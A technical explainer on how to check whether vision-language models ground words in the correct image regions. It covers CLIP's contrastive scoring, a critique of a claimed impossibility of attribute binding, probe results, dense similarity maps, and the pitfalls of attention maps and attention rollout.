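# Verifying that vision-language models ground words in the right image regions

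## How these models join words to images, and what grounding means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Some of these models score how well a caption fits an image. Others generate text to answer questions about an image, describe it, or follow instructions that mention things in it. A model grounds a word when it uses the image region the word refers to as evidence for that word. Verifying grounding means checking whether the model used that region, which a correct answer alone seldom shows.

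Suppose a photograph shows a dog asleep on a sofa, and a model asked "Is there a dog?" answers "yes". It may have used the pixels of the dog. It may have relied on the rest of the room, since a water bowl and a chewed blanket usually mean a dog. Or it may have barely used the image. People tend to ask about things that are there, so a model that has learned from their questions can score well by answering "yes" most of the time. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) reports this habit in early question-answering systems. A model's language prior is what it would expect from the text and its training alone, without looking at the image. All three routes give the same correct answer, but if the dog were removed and the room left unchanged, only the first would lead to "no".

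### From pixels to image tokens

Most current models begin by cutting the image into small squares called patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained models on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so each picture had 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. A patch's embedding is called an image token. The model also splits text into words or pieces of words and looks up an embedding for each.

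Most vision-language models process an image with an encoder, a separate network in which the patches exchange information, before passing it to the language model. Designs vary, even within one model family. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models use an encoder that takes 16-pixel patches and gives the language model at most 70 to 1,120 image tokens, depending on the setting. The 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder and uses a single matrix multiplication to convert raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into inputs for the language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one image token and also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

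Each image token corresponds to a position in the picture, but once the patches have exchanged information, its embedding also contains information about other positions. A token at the dog's position may contain information about the sofa, and vice versa, which matters when reading a heat map.

### Attention and logits

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. From each token's embedding the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ is

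$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $q_t$ is the query of the first token, $k_j$ the key of the second, $d$ the length of these vectors, and $m$ runs over every token that $t$ may attend to. This is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds up the value vectors in those proportions and uses the sum to update token $t$. Each layer runs several such operations side by side, known as heads, and a model stacks dozens of layers.

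In its last step, a model that writes text gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "yes" has a logit of 3, "no" has a logit of 1, and all other logits are much lower, "yes" gets a probability of about 88%. Many tests of grounding track the logit or the probability instead of the word, because a change in the image can shift either one without changing the answer.

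### Three designs

The contrastive model keeps image and text apart until the last step. In CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, one encoder reduces the whole image to a single vector and another does the same for the caption. After scaling both to length one, their dot product is the cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. Training minimises

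$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image $i$ matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ matches its own image better than it matches the other images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. At CLIP's starting value of 0.07, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable.

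According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), CLIP's training signal "relies solely on pairwise identity matching". The loss has no term for image regions or individual words. If no other caption in the batch mentions a sofa, the model can match the picture to "a dog on a sofa" from the sofa alone. To ask CLIP whether an image shows a dog, a user compares the image's similarity to "a photo of a dog" with its similarity to another caption. Text tokens never attend to image tokens, so there is no text-to-image attention map to inspect.

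Generative models need a closer join between text and images. The older method adds separate cross-attention layers to a language model. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) froze a pretrained language model and inserted new layers whose queries come from the text and whose keys and values come from the image. The output of each new layer is multiplied by a learned gate that starts at zero, so the network at first behaves exactly like the language model alone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's use of the same approach, with a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer.

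The other way is to place the image tokens in the same sequence as the text, so that the language model's ordinary attention connects them. LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL do this, and *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominant approach. Both kinds of generative model also use contrastive models as ready-made encoders. For example, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists a CLIP encoder in Llama 3.2 and an encoder from SigLIP, a later contrastive model, in LLaVA-OneVision.

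### Why "cross-attention map" has two meanings

Papers on both generative designs include pictures of the attention weights from a word to the image tokens, and they often use the same name for these weights in both designs. *Test-Time Computing for Referring Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) refers to cross-attention layers in a model whose image and text tokens share one sequence. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) treats the weights from the two designs as the same object, "a token-level text-to-vision attention distribution". But the two sets of weights differ in a way that affects how to interpret them.

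In a separate cross-attention layer, the softmax runs over image tokens only, so each word's attention weights over the picture must sum to 1, even for a word like "the". *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that certain image tokens in Llama 3.2 draw more attention than the rest in layer after layer. In a shared sequence, attention is divided among the image, the question, the instructions and the words already written. *DyCo-RL* (2026) adds up the weights on all image tokens to measure the share of attention that goes to the picture. If that share is 0.10, with 0.06 on a dog, a map rescaled for display puts 60% of its heat on the dog, although 94% of the attention went elsewhere.

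Flamingo-style layers leave the image tokens as the encoder produced them, whereas in a shared sequence every layer of the language model updates them. Flamingo itself first condenses the image into 64 tokens that don't correspond to particular patches, so a map over those tokens can't be overlaid directly on the photograph.

The effect of text-to-image attention also depends on the layer. In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off this attention layer by layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a shared-sequence model with 32 layers. Without retraining, the model kept 93.5% of its average benchmark performance when the attention was left on in only eight layers, most of them in the first half. It kept 63% when the attention was on in only the other 24 layers, and 46% when it was off in every layer. An attention map from one of those 24 layers may look convincing even if that layer's text-to-image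 attention contributed little to the answer.

### Localisation, reliance and correctness

Part of the confusion about grounding arises because two lines of research use the word differently. In phrase localisation, a system "grounds" the phrase "a brown dog" by producing the right box in the image. Datasets such as Flickr30k Entities, from 2015, link phrases in photo captions to boxes that people drew. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* still uses the word this way. In visual question answering, a grounded answer is one that depends on the right part of the picture. Researchers in that field found that models could score well while neglecting the image. If most training questions that began "Is the banana" had the answer "yes", the models learned to say "yes". Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj recount that the best models of 2018 lost more than 20 points on VQA-CP, a reshuffled benchmark in which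 answers common in training were rare in the test.

Localisation, reliance and correctness are therefore separate claims. Localisation means that the map or box produced for a word agrees with the region where people mark the object. Reliance means that the output causally depends on the region, so changing the region changes the output. Correctness concerns only the answer. The cases below use the same photograph and a question that leaves more room for error, "What animal is on the sofa?"

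| What happens | Map lands on the dog | Answer changes if the dog is painted out | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog", from the animal's own pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Dog", guessed from the room; map on the water bowl | No | No | Yes |
| "Dog", guessed from the room; map on the dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Cat", from misreading the animal; map on the cushions | No | Yes | No |
| "Cat", the model's habitual reply; map on the dog | Yes | No | No |

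Grounding requires a model to rely on the right image region. It does not require a correct answer, since a model can use the region that shows a dog and still be wrong about the dog. Relying on the right region is also not quite enough for grounding, because the model may have used the dog's collar in that region rather than the dog itself.

Measurements bear the separation out. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* (2026) reports that accuracy exceeded its grounding score in all eight models it tested, by 6.3 to 14.1 points. A gap between two averages cannot show which answers lacked support. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, sorted individual answers instead. They ran each question with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones, and counted an answer as grounded if it survived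 the second condition and changed in the third. For OSCAR+, a strong model of its time, the answers divided as follows:

| OSCAR+ | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Not grounded | 49.6% | 24.1% |

Given only the irrelevant objects, the model still answered 49.6% of the questions correctly. That figure is probably too high because the annotations are incomplete. For example, if they mark only one player for a question about a football shirt, teammates in the same shirt count as irrelevant. OSCAR+ also predates today's generative models. But all four cells contain many cases, which accuracy alone would not show.

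A model can rely on particular image regions even when nobody has checked localisation, that is, whether a person would have marked the same regions. On V* Bench, a visual question-answering test, *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked the regions to which its model attended most, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions left it at 77.7%. A model can also do without a region that a person has marked, as Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) show in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*. They deleted the contents of a box that a person had drawn around a tennis racket and asked "Is there a tennis racket?" The model's confidence barely changed. The deleted pixels may have contributed to the original answer, but the model didn't need them because the question and the rest of the scene were enough.

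### Plausibility, faithfulness and the scores

An attribution map gives each image region a score that is meant to show how much it contributed to an output. A map is faithful if it matches what drove the output, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. If a model guessed "dog" from a water bowl, a faithful map would highlight the bowl and look like a mistake, while a map that highlighted the dog would be plausible but misleading. A poor localisation score is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have used the wrong region, or it may have used the right one and the map failed to show it.

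Ky and colleagues class the two most common localisation scores as measures of plausibility. Intersection over union divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover together. If a person and a model each draw a 100 × 100 pixel box, and the model's is 50 pixels further right, the boxes share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, which gives a score of 0.33. The PASCAL VOC challenge, which set the convention for object detection, required at least 0.5, so the model's box would fail. Patch size also limits the score. If a 24 × 24 pixel object lies inside a single 48 × 48 patch, a map that highlights exactly that patch scores 576/2,304, or 0.25.

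The pointing game is more lenient. It checks whether the hottest point of the map falls inside the marked object and reports how often it does. The score depends a good deal on object size, since a random point hits a dog that fills 40% of the picture 40% of the time.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three objects that are in the image, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that the model invented. The real object scores higher in five of the six pairs of real and invented objects, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not fix a threshold, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold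 someone needs.

Evidence about grounding comes from proofs about what a contrastive score can represent, from attention and attribution maps, and from probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. Researchers also change the image and measure how the answer changes, often using insertion and deletion scores. Benchmarks count errors, such as claims that an absent object is present, which CHAIR and POPE both measure. Researchers can also ask the model what it saw.

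## What a single image-text similarity score can represent

A contrastive model such as CLIP scores how well a caption matches a picture with one number, the cosine similarity of their vectors. Suppose the picture shows a blue cube and a red ball. If the vectors don't encode which colour belongs to which object, "a blue cube and a red ball" and "a red cube and a blue ball" get the same score. A high score for the correct caption is then no evidence that the model grounded "blue" in the cube. Matching attributes to objects is called binding, and CLIP often fails at it. Kang, Song and colleagues argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) that the cause is geometric and that retraining cannot remove it.

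### The impossibility argument

CLIP scales every vector to length one, so all its embeddings lie on a sphere. Kang and colleagues imagine a perfect encoder that can place any image or caption anywhere on that sphere, and they set four conditions for the placement:

- **Basic content.** An image of a cube and a ball is closer to "cube" than to "cone". Two images of a cube that differ only in colour or position are closer to each other than to an image of something else.
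- **Attribute binding.** An image of a blue cube is closer to "blue" than an image of a red cube is. The picture of a blue cube and a red ball has a different vector from the picture of a red cube and a blue ball, so their cosine similarity is below 1.
- **Spatial relations.** Moving an object changes the vector, and images that share a layout are closer than images that don't.
- **Negation.** "Not a chair" is further from "chair" than from any other text. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are, because most pictures fit both negations.

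According to the abstract, no such space can meet any two of the four conditions. The proofs support a narrower claim, since each shows only that the basic content condition conflicts with one other condition.

For binding, the proof begins with a lemma about pictures of two objects. Let $v_1,\dots,v_M$ be the image vectors of $M$ single objects, and let $u$ be the vector of a picture that contains objects 1 and 2. Kang and colleagues turn the basic-content condition into an objective, in which $u$ should be as close as possible to $v_1$ and $v_2$ and as far as possible from the rest:

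$$u=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\Big[u\cdot v_1+u\cdot v_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M}u\cdot v_j\Big]=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\,u\cdot\Big(2v_1+2v_2-\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_j\Big)$$

They treat the last sum as zero, reasoning that vectors in a high-dimensional space point in all directions and cancel. The expression is then largest when $u$ points along $v_1+v_2$, so the embedding of a two-object picture is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, rescaled to length one.

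The next lemma deals with colour. The vector for a picture of a blue cube has to stay close to the vectors for pictures of cubes in general, so Kang and colleagues write it as a slightly shortened cube vector plus a multiple of the vector for the word "blue". They call this a "strong assumption" because it means that "blue" shifts every object's vector in the same direction.

A small example shows the result. Let cube be (1, 0, 0, 0), ball (0, 1, 0, 0), "blue" (0, 0, 1, 0) and "red" (0, 0, 0, 1). An object vector shortened to 0.8 plus 0.6 of a colour vector has length one, so the two pictures come out as

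$$\begin{aligned}\text{blue cube}+\text{red ball}&=(0.8,0,0.6,0)+(0,0.8,0,0.6)=(0.8,0.8,0.6,0.6)\\ \text{red cube}+\text{blue ball}&=(0.8,0,0,0.6)+(0,0.8,0.6,0)=(0.8,0.8,0.6,0.6)\end{aligned}$$

After rescaling, both pictures have the same vector, (0.57, 0.57, 0.42, 0.42), so no caption can be closer to one than to the other, and no later processing of the vector can tell them apart. Other researchers have accepted the result without questioning it. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites it as a sign of "an architectural trade-off built into CLIP's design".

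### The conditions alone do not produce the conflict

The four conditions are inequalities, but the lemma's proof makes the much stronger assumption that the picture's position on the sphere maximises an objective. The basic content condition doesn't include this objective. It only requires the picture to be closer to "cube" than to "cone", and many positions satisfy that.

Adding a fifth number to each vector in the example shows how much depends on this. The picture of the blue cube and red ball gets 0.1, the swapped picture gets −0.1, and the vectors are rescaled. Each correct caption sits at the same point as its picture. Both pictures still have a similarity of 0.56 to "cube" and "ball" and 0 to an unrelated object such as "cone", but the correct caption now scores 1.00 and the swapped one 0.98. Every inequality for basic content and binding holds, and the lemma's objective falls by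 only half a percent.

The same way around the impossibility also works with more objects and colours. Because the argument involves finitely many concepts and the inequalities are strict, they all still hold after a small enough change to the two-object vectors. If each scene has its own unit vector and its caption has the same vector, the right caption scores 1 and every other caption scores less. The impossibility therefore does not follow from the inequalities, though it does hold for encoders that maximise this particular objective and in which a colour shifts all objects alike.

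Kang and colleagues test the assumption about colour by adding random noise to the shift, and find that the two pairings keep a cosine similarity of about 1. But the binding condition only requires a value below 1. Random noise also represents an encoder that ignores pairing, whereas an encoder trained to record pairing would produce a consistent difference in the shift.

The cancellation step is also flawed, because random unit vectors average out to nearly zero but the objective contains their sum. The sum of $M$ independent random unit vectors has a typical length of $\sqrt{M}$. For 100 objects that is 10, while $2v_1+2v_2$ has a length of about 2.8, so the proof drops the larger term. The sum is exactly zero if the vectors form a regular simplex, in which every pair is at the same angle. Kang and colleagues use that arrangement in their proof about negation, and the lemma is sound there.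 Trained models appear to fit neither case. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* describes CLIP's embeddings as lying on a thin, off-centre shell, and *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) cites further evidence that they are unevenly spread. This doesn't refute a claim about ideal encoders, but it is a reason not to expect the formula to describe CLIP closely.

The proofs for the other two conditions rely on similar steps. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues compare one picture with a second that shares an object's location and a third that shares the relation between the objects. The part of the vector that encodes layout should overlap in both comparisons, but their objective makes the layout parts of the second and third pictures exact opposites. An encoder could instead use separate directions for location and relation, and the first picture's vector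 could have a component along each. For negation, the objective puts "not a chair" directly opposite "chair". The similarity of "not a chair" to "not a penguin" then equals that of "chair" to "penguin", which violates the condition. Adding a shared "not" direction to negated captions avoids this. If "not a chair" is −0.6 times the chair vector plus 0.8 times the "not" direction, and "not a penguin" is built the same way, the similarity of "not a chair" is −0.6 to "chair", about 0 to "penguin" and about 0.64 to "not a penguin". *SpaceVLM* (2025) models negation differently, treating "dog" as a region of the sphere and using a similarity threshold to determine whether an image falls inside it.

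### Binding within each encoder

If CLIP gave the two pairings the same vector, nobody could recover the cube's colour from that vector. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, using three synthetic datasets: CLEVR, which has simple coloured shapes; PUG:SPAR, which has rendered animals whose attributes are tied to their position; and PUG:SPARE, their own version of PUG:SPAR without that link.

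In the first experiment, CLIP did little better than chance at choosing between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Linear probes were then trained separately on the image vectors and the text vectors to identify the attribute of one particular object, such as the colour of the cube, and tested on pairings absent from their training data.

| | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
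| CLIP picks the correct caption (chance 0.50) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Probe on image vectors | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probe on text vectors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Correct caption picked after a learned linear map | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing among all the attributes, which gives an accuracy of 0.12 or 0.25. That baseline is too low, because a probe that could identify the two colours present, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. Their more informative control uses encoders trained to recognise every attribute without linking it to an object. Probes on those encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Probes on CLIP's image vectors score well above the image control. The margin is smaller for text, and the high text control score suggests that an encoder can retain some binding without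 being trained to.

The image result weakened in harder scenes but still held. As the number of objects grew, accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for images but stayed above 0.8 for text. In another test, the task was to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes, so the only new thing about the sphere was its combination of colour and shape. A linear classifier on the image vectors stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while matching the image to captions stayed at chance.

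So CLIP's vectors contain the binding, but the similarity score makes almost no use of it. Koishigarina and colleagues explain this as misalignment: the image encoder and the text encoder record pairings in different directions. To correct it they left both encoders unchanged and learned a single matrix $A$, so that the score becomes

$$s(x,c)=f(x)\cdot A\,g(c)$$

where $f(x)$ is the image vector and $g(c)$ the caption vector. They trained $A$ with swapped captions as wrong answers. It has about 590,000 parameters, against 428 million for the full model, and it brought accuracy to between 0.94 and 0.97. On the same test images, unmodified CLIP scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

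That success is hard to reconcile with the broad form of the impossibility claim. The new score still compares one image vector with one text vector. The transformed text vectors no longer have length one, but adding an extra number to each can bring them all to the same length. If every image vector gets a zero in that place, the score is again a cosine similarity, up to a constant factor. The modified model therefore represents each picture and each caption as a point on a sphere, which is the kind of space the claim is about, and it separates the pairings. It does not satisfy every condition perfectly, and it is slightly worse than CLIP at classifying single objects. The five-number example suggests a modest trade-off of this kind, because the length given to the pairing reduces the length left for the objects.

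*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) helps reconcile the two papers. It finds that CLIP's scene embeddings break down into object components, and that subtracting one object and adding another gives roughly the embedding of the edited scene, which supports the idea of a sum. But if the component for "blue cube" were exactly "blue" plus "cube", no probe could succeed, so part of that component must depend on the combination.

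Kang and colleagues predicted that neither retraining nor a new scoring function on the same vectors would help. They tested both on spatial relations after brief training on synthetic images. On a four-way test, fine-tuned CLIP scored 25.5% and a small network that took the two vectors as input scored 25.4%, both at chance. These results seem to support the prediction, but they show only that this training setup failed on spatial relations. Koishigarina and colleagues report that their linear map also improves spatial performance when its training data include spatial examples.

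Full retraining can help too. *Long Story Short* (Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) compared models that all keep the single similarity score. On the swapped-attribute part of SugarCrepe++, a benchmark of altered captions, CLIP scored 39.1%. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with shuffled captions as wrong answers, scored 57.5%, and a version fine-tuned on long, detailed captions scored 52.2%. Two other models trained with altered captions did worse overall than plain CLIP. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to poor synthetic captions and to updating too few parameters. The models still make many errors, but their scores vary too much with training for geometry to be the main constraint.

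### Why training can leave a text encoder insensitive to swaps

If the geometry permits binding, the training objective may explain why a model fails to learn it. CLIP learns to pick out an image's caption from the others in its batch. A batch rarely contains the same caption with its colours swapped, so the model can usually find the match from the set of words alone.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, give this a formal treatment. They assume that an image and its caption come from a shared hidden cause $z$, the content that both convey, together with details specific to each, such as lighting or phrasing. Earlier theory treated the caption as a single vector. Chen and colleagues generate it one token at a time, and analyse an idealised version of the contrastive loss:

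$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(c)\|-H(f(x))-H(g(c))$$

The distance term pulls matching images and captions together. The entropy terms $H$ spread the embeddings out, so that the encoders can't minimise the loss by giving everything the same vector. Encoders that minimise the loss recover $z$ and discard the rest, but this doesn't guarantee binding. Chen and colleagues prove that a "pseudo-optimal" text encoder also exists, which reaches the same minimum but gives certain wrong captions the same vector as the right one.

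In the paper's example, "A white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play" mean the same thing, so a good encoder gives them the same vector. An encoder could look at each position separately, list the meanings compatible with the word there, and keep the meaning that appears in every list. For the scene with the white cat, the second word can be "white" or "black" and the third can be "cat" or "dog", and the same choices apply to the later colour and animal. "A white dog and a black cat play" uses an allowed word in every position, so this encoder assigns it the meaning of the original scene.

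Similar theorems cover replaced and added words. An encoder that has learned that "a horse on the grass" means the same as "the grass under a horse" may also accept "the grass on a horse", and another may treat "no flowers" like "flowers". In each case, the pseudo-optimal encoder matches the ideal one on captions that the assumed training process produces. It can go wrong only on other captions, where the loss doesn't correct it. Adding swapped captions to training lets the loss correct these errors, which is consistent with NegCLIP's improvement.

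The theorems show that training could produce such an encoder, but not that CLIP's text encoder is one. Chen and colleagues look for signs of one using the A-distance, which measures how well a classifier can separate two sets of vectors. The A-distance between original and swapped captions was 1.06 for the encoder trained without altered captions and 1.91 for the encoder trained with them. Under the usual definition, $2(1-2e)$ for a classifier with error rate $e$, these values correspond to errors of about 24% and 2%. The first encoder was therefore much less sensitive to swaps, but not completely insensitive. The near-perfect text probes of Koishigarina and colleagues are also evidence against complete insensitivity, at least for short captions about coloured objects. When Chen and colleagues trained models on captions with two successive alterations, average scores rose by 0.9 to 2.1 points.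 Their proofs cover only the text encoder, and for images they rely on a looser argument based on the distance between CLIP's image and text embeddings.

### Dense similarity maps

Kang and colleagues replace the single-vector comparison with a dense cosine similarity map, which uses the vectors CLIP's encoders produce for every image patch and text token before the model condenses each side into a summary. The map is a table with a row for each text token and a column for each patch, and each cell holds the cosine similarity between the two. With room for 30 tokens, 196 patches and an extra column for the image's summary vector, the map has 30 × 197 cells.

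A small convolutional network then reads the map and outputs one score for the image and caption. It sees neither the picture nor the words, only the pattern of similarities. Words such as "above" and "not" have no patch of their own to match, so Kang and colleagues replace their rows with fixed random numbers, one pattern for each word or group of synonyms, which the network can learn to recognise. They left CLIP unchanged and trained the network on about 20,000 examples. The version trained on photographs gave these accuracies, in percent:

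| Test | Chance | CLIP | Dense map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of rendered shapes | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Colours of everyday objects | 50.0 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| Attributes in photographs | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Spatial relations, What'sUp dataset | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Spatial relations, COCO photographs | 50.0 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Negation, COCO photographs | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

The largest gains are 33.2 points on What'sUp and 32.6 on the colours of everyday objects. Kang and colleagues think the improvement comes from the layout of the map, because the columns keep each patch's position and the rows keep the order of the words. Without the fixed rows, the version trained on synthetic images fell from 62.6% to 48.6% on What'sUp. NegCLIP, which uses a single score, did better on attributes in photographs, at 72.4%. Kang and colleagues call the loss in ordinary classification minimal,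 but on a dataset of flower species the version trained on photographs scored 43.7%, against 67.7% for CLIP.

A map of similarities between words and patches does not directly show grounding. Kang and colleagues found that the token for an object often has *low* similarity to the patches that contain it. The network can learn this inverted pattern, but a person who looks for the brightest cells would pick the wrong region. Each patch vector also contains information from other patches. Better accuracy shows that the map holds useful information about layout and pairing, but testing whether the score relies on the cube's own pixels would still require changing those pixels.

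### Checking a contrastive model

The most useful practical check is to compare the image's score for the correct caption, such as "a blue cube and a red ball", with its score for the swapped version, "a red cube and a blue ball". A high score for the correct caption alone may reflect only the presence of those colours and shapes, and CLIP's results on the synthetic sets suggest that it usually does. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about which colour belongs to which shape, but the similarity score may not use that information. Applying the linear map, for example, changes which caption the model chooses even though both encoders extract the same information as before. A check therefore has to use the same scoring rule as the deployed system.

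Low scores are also harder to interpret when an image contains many objects. If an image vector were an equal sum of $k$ unrelated object vectors, its similarity to each would be $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two objects, 0.50 for four and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found a similar decline in COCO photographs. When a photograph contained more than six to eight objects, it was about as similar to the names of those objects as random noise was. A fixed threshold for "dog" could therefore miss a dog in a busy street even if the image vector encoded it.

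Passing the swap test would not show whether a model can locate the cube or which part of the image it relies on, because a single score contains no information about location. The model could prefer the right caption by using the cube's pixels or a cue elsewhere in the image that tends to appear with blue cubes.

None of this transfers directly to generative models. The argument about sums on a sphere does not apply to them because their text tokens attend to many image tokens, and their answers come from logits rather than the cosine of two summary vectors. But removing the two-vector bottleneck does not guarantee binding. Koishigarina and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder, did poorly in an earlier version of the red-sphere task, although a linear classifier can find the sphere from CLIP's image vector alone.

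## Reading attention weights as a map of evidence

Unlike CLIP, which gives a single score, generative models provide a set of attention weights from each word to each image token. Anyone with access to a model's internals can overlay those weights on the photograph to see where they are high. This takes only one run of the model, which helps explain why attention maps are so common. But the map depends on several choices, and a region with high weights may have had little to do with the answer.

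### Making a map for one word

To make a map for the word "dog" in a generated caption, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. Choose the query position, meaning the token whose attention the map will show. A model predicts each word from the position before it, so the weights that helped produce "dog" in "a dog" are the ones at "a". The weights at "dog" help to predict whatever comes next.
2. Choose which layers to read, and which heads within them.
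3. For each image token, average the weights from the chosen heads, and discard the weights on text.
4. Arrange the averages in the order of the patches. With 256 image tokens this gives a grid of 16 × 16 numbers.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and rescale it so that the highest value is the brightest.

If $S$ is the set of chosen heads and $a^{(\ell,h)}_{tj}$ is the weight that query position $t$ gives image token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the score of that token is

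$$e_j=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in S}a^{(\ell,h)}_{tj}$$

The last step, interpolation, can make the model's attention look more precise than it is. The grid has only one value per patch, so if the highlighted area follows the dog's back smoothly, that smoothness comes from the interpolation.

The choice of layers matters a great deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), using questions about documents, receipts, infographics and photographs containing text. People had marked the region of each image that held the answer. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a token in the marked region gets more attention than a token outside it.

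| Layers averaged | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.682 | 0.594 | 0.565 |
| All | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.595 |
| Second half | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.659 |
| Best tenth | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.800 |

Gemma's attention map goes from slightly better than chance to fairly accurate when it uses only the best tenth of layers, although the model is unchanged. But Liu and colleagues found those layers by comparing each layer's map with human-drawn boxes on a small set of examples. Because they selected the layers for localisation, good localisation on new pictures does not show whether the model relied on those layers for its answer.

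Averaging over heads can also hide the object. Suppose one of four heads gives the dog a weight of 0.30 and the other three each give 0.30 to a patch of blank wall. The average is 0.075 for the dog and 0.225 for the wall, so the wall looks three times as bright in the averaged map. A map from the first head alone would show only the dog.

The query position affects which heads appear to attend to the object. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they gave a known target region, and kept the top 100. They read the attention from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the generated answer. When they switched between these positions, a median of only 49 heads stayed in the top 100. Switching the type of question kept 55, and switching from comic strips to photographs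 kept 84. Two random halves of the same data shared at least 96, so chance explains little of the turnover.

### Following attention through several layers

A map from one layer misses indirect routes. The word "animal" in the question may collect information from the dog's patch in an early layer, and the last token may then read it from "animal" without attending to the picture at all. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020 for text models, tries to follow such routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

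$$R^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\left(A^{(\ell)}+I\right)R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of each token's embedding that passes through the layer unchanged. Row $t$ of the final $R$ shows how much of token $t$ the method traces back to each input token.

In the first layer of a hypothetical two-layer model, "animal" gives 0.8 of its attention to the dog's patch and 0.2 to itself, while the last token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the last token gives 0.5 to "animal" and 0.5 to itself. Neither layer's map for the last token shows any attention to the picture. Rollout halves the two weights that connect the last token to the dog's patch through "animal", to 0.4 and 0.25, and multiplies them, which gives the patch a score of 0.10.

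The formula assumes that attention and the unchanged embedding always contribute equally. It also gives every head equal weight and leaves out everything a layer does apart from attention. Averaging the heads brings back the blank-wall problem, which now compounds over dozens of layers.

### Why a bright patch can mislead

Some image tokens, called attention sinks, draw a lot of weight whatever the question is. The softmax forces each head's weights to sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, and in many heads it goes to the same few tokens. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports that sinks in Qwen3-VL-4B kept the centre of the attention map in almost the same place whichever object the question named.

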